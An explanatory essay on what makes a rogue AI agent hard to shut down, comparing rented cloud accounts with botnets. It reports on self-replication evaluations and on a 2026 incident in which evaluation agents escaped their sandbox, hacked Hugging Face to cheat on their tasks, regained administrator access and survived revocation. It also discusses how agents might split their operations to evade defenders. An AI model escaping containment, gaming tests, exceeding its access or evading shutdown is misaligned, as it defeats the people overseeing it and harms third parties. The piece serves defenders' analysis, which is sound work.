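# Infected Devices and Cloud Accounts: Which Make a Rogue AI Agent Harder to Shut Down?

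## What does it mean to shut down a rogue AI agent?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts and obtains resources without the authorisation of any person or organisation responsible for it. It needs machines to run on, which it can get mainly by renting computing power from a cloud provider or by breaking into other people's computers. A provider can close a rented account at once, but no single party can switch off ten thousand infected routers, cameras and home computers spread across as many homes. Few of those devices can run a capable AI model, but the claim is that they could still matter a great deal for a rogue agent's survival and concealment, even if they do almost none of its computing.

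No single person seems to have originated this claim. It combines older security work on botnets with newer work on AI systems that copy themselves. A botnet is a set of infected devices that one operator controls remotely, often through a command server that sends them instructions. Police and technology companies fight botnets with takedowns, which are legal or technical operations that disable the network, usually by seizing its internet domains and command servers. Some botnets have survived takedowns, and the botnet half of the argument is based on those cases.

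The other half comes from AI safety. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argued that once an AI system can reliably copy itself, shutting down servers stops working as a safety measure. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) wrote that a spreading agent would have "no single off switch", because defenders would have to disable every copy. They trace the threat model to METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which in 2024 described rogue agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

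*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes closest to making the whole claim. It lists botnets of gaming PCs among the ways an agent might get computing power, with the caveat that the hardware would be mixed and the throughput slow and uneven. It also describes a hypothetical deployment in which capable agents on strong machines work alongside small models on weak ones, plus simple scripts for reviving machines that have gone down.

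Rohlf (2024) complained that fears of uncontrolled AI replication rarely rest on any analysis of similar autonomous systems, what constrained them, or the economics. The complaint is fair, and botnets are a good place to start answering it because they are real and defenders have been trying to get rid of them for a long time.

### What has to be running

An agent is more than a model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop: the system plans a step towards its task, acts through the tools it has, observes the result and goes round again. The model does the planning. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back in and keeps notes so that the work can go on over many steps. (Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for the extra tools and memory.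 Many others say harness for the lot.)

The trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Besides the weights and harness, a rogue agent has stored state (its notes on what it was doing and which machines it controls) and credentials (the passwords, keys and payment accounts that give it access to everything else). IAPS estimates that the weights of a large, current, openly available model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, and describes the surrounding software, configuration files and state as lightweight.

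To act, the agent needs inference, which means running its model to produce output. Inference requires a GPU host, a machine whose graphics processor has enough memory for that agent's model. The harness must also be running, either on the same machine or on a much less powerful one connected to it. The weights, notes and credentials only need to be stored as files somewhere. An agent that has lost its last GPU host has therefore stopped, but all the files needed to restart it may still exist.

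Some agents hold no weights. They send requests to a model on its developer's servers, and the developer can cut them off after noticing unusual use. IAPS calls this arrangement a single point of failure. Ending access to a resource one controls is called revocation. Where revocation by one company is enough to stop the model, infected devices do little to make the agent harder to shut down. They could matter more when the agent holds its own copy of the weights or uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

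### What a machine can do for the agent

A machine's usefulness to a rogue agent depends on the job. One rented server with data-centre graphics processors is more useful for running the model than a great many routers.

Machines can also provide persistence, which is an agent's ability to keep running, or to return, after defenders act against it. A machine can do this by storing something the agent would need to start again, or by running a small program that reacts when the main machines stop responding. Neither takes much hardware, so a machine's value for persistence depends on whether the agent can still use it after the defenders have finished. A neglected camera in somebody's home may well be more useful for this than a server in a company with a security team.

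An infected device can also help conceal an agent by acting as a residential proxy, a household internet connection that carries someone else's traffic and makes it appear to come from that home. IAPS includes a proxy network in its sketch of an agent's initial set-up, as a way to stop defenders from tracing activity back to the agent's more important machines. A device used this way relays traffic but does not run the AI model.

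Infected devices could therefore be nearly useless for computing but still help an agent persist, stay hidden, or both. For example, a device might hide an agent well for months but do nothing to restore it once the agent's GPU host is gone.

I think much of the argument also depends on what an agent must store to survive a shutdown. IAPS holds that a backup must be fully self-contained, including the model's weights, because defenders may seize or destroy the machines that host the model. That would rule out most household devices, which can't store several hundred gigabytes. But the same report makes an exception for open-weight models. Their weights are publicly available online, so the agent might only need to preserve its own software. A thousand cameras that store only the agent's notes and software could not restore an agent built on stolen, private weights, but they might restore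 one built on a public model if a GPU host is available to run it.

### Paused, weakened or gone

People use "shut down" for outcomes that leave defenders in very different positions.

The mildest form of shutdown is a pause, in which no copy of the model is running but the agent's pieces survive. Closing the right cloud account can achieve this. Any software still running on the leftover devices is ordinary code that the agent or someone else wrote beforehand. It can retry the same few things, but it can't work out a way past an obstacle that its author didn't foresee. This makes a pause more valuable to defenders than it sounds, because they can change the conditions while the agent can't adapt.

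An agent can also lose capability without stopping. For example, if defenders close its rented servers, it might keep running with a smaller model on someone's gaming PC. The defenders have most of what they wanted if the smaller model can barely carry out a task, but they have only delayed the agent if it can get access to a large machine again.

Elimination means that no copies of the agent remain, running or dormant, and that it has no working credentials and no infected devices that would fetch or start a new copy. With an open-weight model, defenders cannot delete every copy of the weights, so elimination has to mean removing everything else that made up that particular agent. If a stranger later downloads the same model and sets it loose, that is a new agent and a new incident. Elimination is also the hardest outcome to confirm, because even after a provider sees an account close, there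 may be copies that nobody has found.

According to IAPS, to cut off the machines directly, defenders must spot the agent's activity among legitimate AI workloads, tie it to particular machines, and act before it moves elsewhere. They can also freeze payment accounts or block domains and network addresses, which may amount to a shutdown even though the machines are untouched. A cloud provider can act only on its own machines and accounts, so if the agent also has infected devices, the provider's action could pause it without eliminating it.

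### Why many machines can fail as one

Suppose an agent has accounts with five cloud providers, and defenders have a 50% chance of removing each one in a given week. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of removing all five that week is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose one payment card pays for all five accounts, and the agent loses them only if the bank cancels the card, which has a 50% chance of happening that week. The agent then has a 50% chance of losing everything, the same as if it had a single account. Engineers call this common-cause failure, the loss of many resources at once because they share a weak point.

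Real cases fall in between. Let *c* be the chance that the shared weak point fails this week, *p* the chance of losing each resource separately if it does not, and *n* the number of resources. The chance of losing everything is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With *c* at 10%, *p* at 50% and five resources, that comes to about 13%. With a thousand resources it is 10%, and adding more doesn't lower it further. Extra machines help the agent only to the extent that they fail independently. A botnet of a hundred thousand devices that all take commands from one server, with no fallback, is in this respect closer to one resource than to a hundred thousand.

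Having devices that fail independently is not enough for an agent to survive long-term either. Suppose each device has a 50% chance of failing in any week and the agent gains no new ones. With five devices, the chance that at least one is left falls to 50% after about three weeks. With a thousand devices, this takes about ten and a half weeks, so two hundred times as many devices add less than eight weeks. To last for years at that rate of loss, the agent would have to keep replacing the devices it lost.

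The parts also aren't interchangeable. If the agent has ten thousand infected devices but only one GPU host, and defenders have a 50% chance of removing that host this week, the agent has a 50% chance of stopping this week unless it finds another host in time. The percentages are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to any part the agent can't run without. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI-driven worms, programs that spread by copying themselves from machine to machine. Such a worm may spread faster than people can respond and may have no single command server, but it still needs vulnerable machines within reach, working credentials or means of attack, and computing power for planning. Household devices can supply many of the machines but are much less useful for planning.

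### How much of this has happened

Very little self-replication by AI agents has been seen outside laboratories. Air and colleagues got open-weight models to copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable servers, and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes replication through a contained test network. Grey and Segerie judged in September 2025 that models could not robustly deploy working copies of themselves, and these results make that judgement out of date. But they are little evidence of whether the copies would survive, because Air and colleagues' servers lacked the defensive layers of real deployments and the worm experiment was not designed to test long-term persistence.

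An AI agent that can replicate itself won't necessarily do so unasked. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute measured a rise in replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

The closest thing to a real-world case came in July 2026, when agents from an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), citing Hugging Face's disclosure, reports that the agents used many short-lived computing environments and a control channel that moved by itself across public services. Such behaviour can leave each host with only a partial view of the campaign. The paper treats the disclosure as preliminary and says that this kind of durability has the least literature of the five classes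 of threat it reviews. Breaking into a company also does not show that agents can sustain themselves indefinitely. As of October 2026, there is no publicly known population of rogue agents that obtains its own machines, replaces its losses and outlasts efforts to remove it.

IAPS considers 2028 to 2030 a reasonable guess for when agents could run whole cyber campaigns at the level of a sophisticated criminal group. It bases this on past trends, including one in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. Air and colleagues cite a newer doubling time of roughly four months, so such agents may arrive sooner. IAPS does not expect operators to lose control of the first such agents, because a runaway agent would have to sustain itself, keep to its own objectives and resist shutdown by several parties at once.

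## How fast can a cloud provider cut off a rogue agent?

A cloud provider owns the machines it rents out and can stop any of them within minutes. But it first has to notice that something is wrong, work out which account is responsible, and decide that the evidence justifies cutting off a customer. This takes much longer, and the agent keeps running in the meantime.

Once the provider decides to cut off the agent, it suspends the account's credentials so that the agent can't rent more machines or open stored files. Existing machines may keep running, and a program that already holds temporary credentials can often use them until they expire, so the provider also has to stop the machines. It then has to clean up the account, which may contain the agent's weights and notes. The agent may also have sent copies elsewhere.

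If these steps happen one after another, the time an agent has on the provider's machines is their sum:

time running = noticing + tracing + deciding + suspending credentials + stopping machines

The total excludes clean-up because the agent has already stopped on those machines by then, but clean-up affects whether the agent can come back. Stopping a machine is the shortest step, so nearly all the time a provider could save is in noticing, tracing and deciding.

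In December 2025, Amazon described a campaign in which criminals used stolen customer credentials to mine cryptocurrency and had their miners running within ten minutes of gaining access. A rogue agent would probably take longer to start running because it has to move its weights. At one gigabit per second, transferring the 150 to 800 gigabytes that IAPS estimates for a large open-weight model would take between 20 minutes and two hours.

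Providers rarely publish how long they take to notice and close an abused account. The example with the best timing data comes from an AI company dealing with its own agents.

### The Hugging Face incident, step by step

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. Agents taking the test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI's later technical report lists events to the minute, which makes it possible to time most of the steps.

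Accounts of when the attack began differ slightly. Fortune (2026), using dates that Hugging Face released, puts it at 9 to 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July. The two accounts seem to differ on what counts as the attack, since the agents spent 9 July escaping the test environment and setting up outside it. The table below starts from the first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's servers. All times are UTC.

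| Step | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First confirmed leak, 11 July, 04:38 | Security alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Tracing and deciding | Security alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the test runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Removing access | Responders begin stopping the test runs, 19 July, 17:37 | Responders delete an administrator account that an agent had created, 20 July, 00:55 | 7 hours 18 minutes |
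| Dealing with copies | Responders begin stopping the test runs, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining version of the model, 29 July | About 10 days |

The first attempt to stop the runs came 205 hours after the first leak, and the alert did not go off until 199 hours after the leak. OpenAI would have saved more than four days by noticing the leak twice as fast, compared with less than three hours by responding to the alert twice as fast.

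In the five and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them, and took control of one of the machines running their environment. One agent also solved the challenge its test had set, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

The attack on Hugging Face moved at a similar pace. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions by day. The agents took 7,677 of them on 11 July and had taken about 94% of the total by the end of 12 July. Those two days were a Saturday and Sunday, so a response on Monday morning would have come after most of the damage. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder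 within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI began stopping the runs before it knew they were connected to Hugging Face. It found the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face, took further containment measures the same day, and made its involvement public on 21 July. The responders only had to trace the alert to something they could switch off, in this case the test, and could work out the rest afterwards.

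The last row of the table shows that the final step, the shutdown itself, can take days. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed six groups of software containers and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made. But OpenAI did not report until 23 July that all workloads using that family of models were shut down, and it later found another saved version, which it shut down on 29 July. A cloud provider looking for someone else's model would know less about what to look for than OpenAI did, because OpenAI was searching its own systems for copies of its own model.

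It's hard to say whether ten or eight days would be typical elsewhere. This case was easy in some ways, because OpenAI owned the machines, the model and the test, and had no customer to upset. But it was harder than usual in another way, because the agents were supposed to be hacking, so signs of hacking were less suspicious than they would be in an ordinary customer's account.

The agents also weren't trying to outlast a shutdown. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a primary driver of the incident was agents trying to cheat on their tasks by looking up solutions. The timings are therefore useful for judging how slowly people respond, but they are weak evidence of how long an agent could resist people actively trying to remove it.

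### OpenAI had noticed before

The table favours OpenAI, because staff there had noticed problems before 19 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a software storage service, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

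So by 27 June OpenAI had noticed and traced the activity, and the failure was in its decision about how to respond. The next attempt to stop the runs for good came 22 days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

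I think this is the part of the incident that applies most widely. The detector worked on 27 June, but the responders lacked a rule for deciding which behaviour was serious enough to stop a run. OpenAI has since said it is writing one, with severity levels and named people who can order a pause. Cloud providers face the same problem with more at stake commercially, because a mistaken shutdown takes a paying customer offline.

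A second opportunity came when the agents' activity knocked the storage service out on 4 July. The next day, responders found evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which came back online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had used it to reach the internet again.

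Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that responders wiped the agents' message board without knowing it existed. The agents had a new one by that afternoon.

OpenAI had revoked the agents' access but had not paused the model, so the model could still look for a new way in, and it found one. A cloud provider would make the same mistake if it canceled a rogue agent's access keys but left the agent's GPU host running.

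On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. They could create new administrator credentials as needed, so deleting individual accounts would not have been enough to keep them out. The files in a closed account therefore matter to a provider even after the agent that wrote them is gone, because another agent may be able to use them.

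Tracing also depends on the tools responders have. Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, but they blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. A provider that discovers this problem during an incident will lose time.

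### What one provider can't do

Hugging Face got the agents out of its systems fairly quickly. According to noze, their last recorded action there came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off network access. This last action came about 58 hours after the first confirmed leak. Hugging Face then rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face could not stop the agents, though, because they were running at OpenAI, where they spent much of the next six days attacking OpenAI's research systems. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible.

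On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company seems to have realised then that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They worked it out on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Each company had evidence that the other needed, but they didn't combine it until four days after the public disclosure.

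The agents also used a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, as a base for some of their activity. They stored files in an account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, using credentials that the account's owner had accidentally exposed online. To each provider, this would have looked like an existing customer using an existing account. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had got into either company's underlying systems.

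Stolen accounts make revocation harder. An account with years of normal use looks less suspicious than a new one. When the provider does suspect misuse, closing the account may take the real customer's website or business offline, so the provider has good reason to contact the customer first or to suspend only the credentials that look stolen. Contacting the customer takes time, and suspending too few credentials may leave the agent with another way in.

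The agent may also be able to replace an account it loses. If a provider takes a week to close each account and the agent needs an hour to get another, the closures barely interrupt it. If the provider takes an hour and the agent needs a week, the agent is stopped nearly all the time. Defenders can therefore close accounts faster or make new ones harder to get. They can also look for something that several accounts share, such as a payment card, and close them all at once.

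### Checking who rents the machines

Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC), are the main way to make new accounts harder to get. A cloud provider might ask for a company registration, a passport or a live video call before it rents out expensive hardware. These checks slow the agent down and give the provider a record to compare with other accounts, which helps with tracing.

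In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models. The department had not issued a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks stem from a separate 2021 order. Unless the department has finalized the rule since, it isn't binding, and American providers can decide how much to ask foreign customers about who they are.

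Even if finished, the rule would cover only American providers and their foreign customers, so an agent could look for a provider in another country or use an American identity. It also wouldn't help with a stolen account, because the real owner has already passed the check.

There is some evidence that identity checks have hindered AI agents. Black and colleagues (2025) built *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that test the separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a secured system, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping it running. Black and colleagues tested five models, which could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks or set up lasting copies.

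Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that threshold in nine groups. A cloud provider might block an applicant after the first failed attempt, so allowing ten is generous.

Those results are from April 2025, and the weaknesses have shifted since. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran RepliBench on five leading models in the third quarter of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access to them. AISI cautioned that it saw the improvements in controlled, simplified environments. A simulated identity check may be much easier to pass than one reviewed by a suspicious employee.

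If that pattern has held, identity checks are becoming a weaker barrier, and more depends on what happens after the agent has its machines. Models have also improved a lot since late 2025, so they may no longer be bad at keeping access.

### What agents do when their machines keep disappearing

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They ran each agent as a service on a cluster (a group of machines under shared management software). The service ran as several identical copies, and an automated process kept removing copies to free up resources. The researchers told the agent that its main job was to keep the service available, and that it must act if the number of copies fell.

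Adding more copies to the original group, the obvious response, wouldn't work because the process would remove those too. To succeed, an agent had to work this out and set up a separate group that the process wasn't shrinking. The researchers scored four steps: checking on the service, deciding to counteract the reductions, launching at least one new copy, and setting up the separate group.

Eighteen of the 21 model variants launched a new copy in at least some runs, but only seven ever completed the last step.

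| Model | Launched a new copy | Set up a separate group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 0% |

In one failed run, Qwen 2.5 72B restored the original group to nine copies each time the number fell. Other models made the opposite mistake of creating more replacements than they needed. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement, then treated the original group's continued shrinking as a sign that it needed another.

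Making unnecessary copies could help defenders notice an agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to create more than three copies in 80% of runs, although it escaped in only 20%. On a rented account, the extra copies would show up in the bill and in the provider's usage records, so an agent that rents ten machines to replace one is easier to notice than an agent that rents a single replacement.

The low scores shouldn't be very reassuring. The report came out in February 2026, but the newest models in this experiment date from around May 2025. Current models are much better at long tasks, and the trick that most of the older ones missed is not very difficult.

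Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that an agent could survive revocation. The old and new groups of copies were on the same cluster, so whoever controlled it could have deleted both. Nobody suspended the agent's credentials or closed its account. The agents sometimes escaped an automated process that was removing one group of copies, but escaping a provider would be much harder.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents would resist shutdown on their own initiative, because the researchers had told them to keep the service running. Their earlier experiment is slightly more worrying, because in some variations a threat of shutdown led models to try to replicate even though their instructions prohibited it.

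### Could defenders lock down rented computing power?

AI safety researchers disagree about how well defenders could keep rogue agents out of the market for computing power. Some think it would be hard to stop an agent from getting money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from spending that money on machines, because governments can regulate the companies that sell computing power. The agent's operation would also become easier to detect as it ran more copies and did more work. And if governments could coordinate to slow AI development as a whole, they could presumably restrict rogue agents too.

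Others think this underestimates how much hardware already exists. Nobody keeps track of most of the world's graphics processors, including gaming cards and data-centre chips, and some sellers and providers ask very little about their customers' identities. An agent with money could pay people to obtain hardware for it. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. On this view, an agent of roughly human ability could split its operation into dozens or hundreds of parts with different accounts and security arrangements, so that finding one would not lead defenders to the rest.

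The argument depends heavily on that last step, which is doubtful because the same model would set up all the parts and may well make the same mistake in each. The agents in OpenAI's test shared tools, credentials and a message board because sharing made them more effective, but OpenAI's responders could also use that shared service to cut the agents off from one another.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. People who consider a lockdown feasible mostly mean that it could limit the scale of the problem, while those who doubt it would work mean that some rogue agents would probably keep running somewhere. The doubters accept that the world could probably keep rogue agents away from most graphics processors, and that the agents' position might get worse as newer chips came under tighter control. They also don't expect rogue agents to compete with large companies.

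How quickly a provider can cut off a rogue agent depends heavily on the size of the agent's model. A common type of AI server has eight Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. IAPS estimates that the weights of a large open-weight model would fit on one or two of these servers, as many as an ordinary start-up might rent. A model with five terabytes of weights would need at least eight servers, with fast connections between them. Providers would be much more likely to notice a customer renting that many, and they could apply strict identity checks to orders of that size without bothering most of their customers.

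Restrictions on rented computing power would therefore probably hurt agents that need a very large model more than agents that can use a smaller one. They would also make infected devices more attractive, because the owners have already paid for them and the agent doesn't have to prove its identity to use them.

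## Why do networks of infected devices survive takedowns?

An infected router has no account that a provider can close, but the network's operator still has to send it instructions. Defenders usually target the systems that carry those instructions. In a typical takedown, they seize command servers and domain names but leave the malware (malicious software) on the devices. The operator may lose control of the network for a few hours or permanently, but most of the devices stay infected, or at least open to infection by somebody else.

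When people say a botnet survived a takedown, they may mean that its operator regained control or only that the devices are still infected. A rogue agent running its own botnet would need control, because infected devices are useless to it if they no longer receive its instructions.

### How operators control a botnet

The simplest botnet has a single command server. If defenders seize that server, or the domain name devices use to find it, the operator loses control of the whole network at once.

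Large networks often use tiers of servers instead. IPIDEA, a China-based company that sells access to millions of home internet connections, used two tiers. An infected device contacted a first-tier server, which gave it a list of second-tier servers, and one of those supplied the traffic for the device to relay. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google counted about 7,400 second-tier servers. Losing a few of them would hardly matter, because the devices could ask the first tier for others, but it would be much worse to lose the first tier or the domain names that lead to it.

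A botnet's servers can all fail together, even if there are many of them. In May 2026, Dutch police acted against a botnet with about 200 servers, all in the Netherlands. According to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026), police seized several of the servers from a hosting provider, which then took the botnet offline. The infected devices were all over the world, but one company could switch off the servers that controlled them.

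Operators can avoid central servers by having the devices pass instructions to each other, an arrangement called peer-to-peer. Defenders then have no command server to seize, so they have to disrupt the lists that tell each device which others to contact, or change the devices themselves. But instructions spread more slowly this way, and researchers can join the network by posing as an infected device and then map it.

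Many botnets also have a fallback for when their usual servers are taken down. The malware may calculate new domain names from a formula, so that the operator can register one and regain contact with the devices. Defenders who work out the formula can register or block the names first. Other fallbacks are harder to block. When Google acted against Glupteba, a botnet of Windows computers, in 2021, it warned in *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* that the operators would probably try to regain control through data stored on the Bitcoin blockchain. No hosting company or domain registry can remove that data. Researchers at Nozomi Networks, a security company, found Glupteba active again in 2022.

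### What a takedown leaves on the devices

SocksEscort sold access to home and small-business routers infected with malware called AVrecon. Security researchers had publicly described AVrecon by July 2023, but the service kept running until police in several countries took it down in March 2026.

The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) reports that, on some router models, the operators replaced the built-in software with a version that started the malware every time the router turned on. This version also disabled updates, so the FBI calls these routers "essentially permanently infected".

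On other models, restarting the router removed the malware. But the security flaw remained, and in at least one case the command servers detected that a router had disconnected and infected it again. Installing the manufacturer's patch could fix the flaw without removing an existing infection.

Seizing the servers therefore affects routers differently. Where a restart clears the malware, the seizure stops that operator from reinfecting the router, so power cuts and owners restarting their routers will gradually clean up some of the network. Permanently infected routers stay infected until somebody replaces them or manages to reinstall their software. Either kind may also carry more than one infection. Lumen, an American company that runs part of the internet's backbone and tracks botnets across it, often finds malware from several proxy operators on the same device.

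Some operations reach the infected devices as well as the servers. In 2023, police cut off Qakbot, a botnet used by ransomware gangs, and removed its malware from hundreds of thousands of computers, according to the security company Intel 471. In April 2026, the FBI sent commands to home routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The Justice Department says these commands collected evidence and reset the settings that the hackers had changed. The FBI needed a court's permission, changed only routers in the United States, and still had to ask owners to complete the repair.

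### Who could clean the devices?

The owner of an infected device can unplug or replace it, but usually sees no reason to, because a hijacked router still provides internet access and a hijacked TV box still plays films. Few of these devices can run antivirus software, so the owner may never get a warning.

The manufacturer can fix the flaw, but it may have stopped supporting the model years ago. AVrecon's operators targeted about 1,200 models from seven manufacturers, so any one manufacturer could have fixed only some of them. Even when a patch exists, many routers don't install it automatically.

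Sometimes the manufacturer is responsible for the infection. In November 2026, Google and its partners took down XCPE, a botnet that included more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google blamed Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, for the malware. Videostrong arranged for it to load when a customer first turned on the box, then sold criminals the ability to install their own software through it. Resetting such a box to its factory settings might well have restored the infection.

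Google can use Play Protect, Android's built-in protection service, to remove some malware, but only from devices it has certified. It could not do this for the devices in BadBox 2.0, another botnet of internet-connected TVs. In *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), Google said the botnet had infected more than 10 million uncertified devices.

Internet providers can often see which customers are contacting known command servers, and can block the connection, as Lumen urges them to do. Blocking stops the devices from receiving instructions but doesn't clean them, and each provider can only do it for its own customers. A provider that phones a customer about a suspicious TV box has to pay for the call, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

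Police powers stop at the border, and SocksEscort had infected devices in 163 countries and servers in seven, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud* reports that officials planned to tell the affected countries about the infected devices. Each country then had to decide what to do about them. Operators can exploit these borders. About a month after the IPIDEA takedown, the operators of a botnet called G3Proxy moved its command servers from mostly American hosting to Chinese hosting. Lumen thinks they did this to avoid a similar takedown.

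Defenders can deal with servers more easily than with infected devices because there are fewer servers and most are at hosting companies that must obey court orders. Cleaning infected devices in a million homes requires cooperation from a million owners, or from someone with the legal and technical power to act for them.

### The takedowns of 2026, and how many devices they involved

Companies and police carried out at least six large operations in 2026. The first targeted IPIDEA, as CyberScoop reported in *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. In March, besides SocksEscort, authorities went after the control systems of four botnets that criminals used to knock websites offline, as CyberScoop reported in *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. The Dutch operation in May targeted the botnet behind Asocks, another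 proxy service, according to NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026).

In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service owned by a publicly traded Israeli company. Two weeks earlier, security firms had linked NetNut to a botnet called Popa, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Google (2026) disabled the Google accounts NetNut used to control its malware and had Play Protect disable apps containing NetNut's code. The operation against XCPE came in November.

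| Network | Month | What defenders seized or disabled | Reported size | Who reported the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA | January | Some control domains and sales websites | About 8.5 million addresses a day | CyberScoop, quoting Lumen |
| SocksEscort | March | 34 domains and 23 servers | 369,000 addresses since 2020 | CyberScoop |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March | Domains, virtual servers and other control systems | 3 million devices in total | CyberScoop |
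| Asocks | May | About 200 servers | At least 17 million devices | NCSC |
| NetNut and Popa | July | Hundreds of domains, plus Google accounts | At least 2 million devices | Google |
| XCPE | November | Control domains and servers | More than 1.3 million TV boxes | Krebs on Security |

These sizes aren't comparable. Researchers can rarely count infected devices directly, so they often count internet addresses instead. One device may use many addresses over time. A home router may get a new address when it reconnects, and a phone may get one when it moves between parts of the mobile network. A device that changed address every day would show up as 30 addresses in a month.

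SocksEscort shows how far the number of addresses can exceed the number of infected devices. The Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service* says that the service had offered 369,000 addresses since 2020 but listed only about 8,000 infected routers in February 2026, or about 46 addresses per listed router. Some of the difference is real turnover, since the service would have lost routers and gained others over almost six years. The FBI's bulletin, however, gives the 369,000 as a number of devices.

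The disagreement over Asocks is even larger. The Dutch authorities counted at least 17 million devices, whereas Lumen, which had been tracking the botnet, saw an average of 100,000 to 200,000 victims. The Dutch announcement doesn't include the counting method or the period covered. If the authorities added up every address they had ever seen, both figures could be right, but the smaller one would be a better guide to how many devices the operators could use on a given day.

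Counting addresses can also understate the number of infected devices. CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* notes that several infected devices in one home usually share a single public address. In addition, no company sees all of the internet's traffic. Lumen saw 8.5 million IPIDEA addresses a day but thought the true number was probably 10 or 11 million. Still, the largest figures tend to be totals over months or years, which usually overstate how many devices an operator has at once.

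### What came back

IPIDEA made the most striking recovery. Immediately after Google's action in January, the number of addresses Lumen saw contacting IPIDEA's servers each day fell by about 40%, from 8.5 million to about 5 million. The service was working again within hours, but the daily count stayed well below its old level for months. IPIDEA's operators began setting up new control servers in late March and had moved their devices to them by mid-May. The botnet passed its old size in early July and later reached close to 10 million addresses a day.

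Much of this recovery depended on what the takedown had missed. Google and its partners disrupted some of IPIDEA's control system, but millions of devices never lost contact with it. The company also had links to at least four other large proxy services, which the takedown did not disrupt. IPIDEA is therefore good evidence that operators can rebuild from a partial loss, but weaker evidence about what happens when they lose everything.

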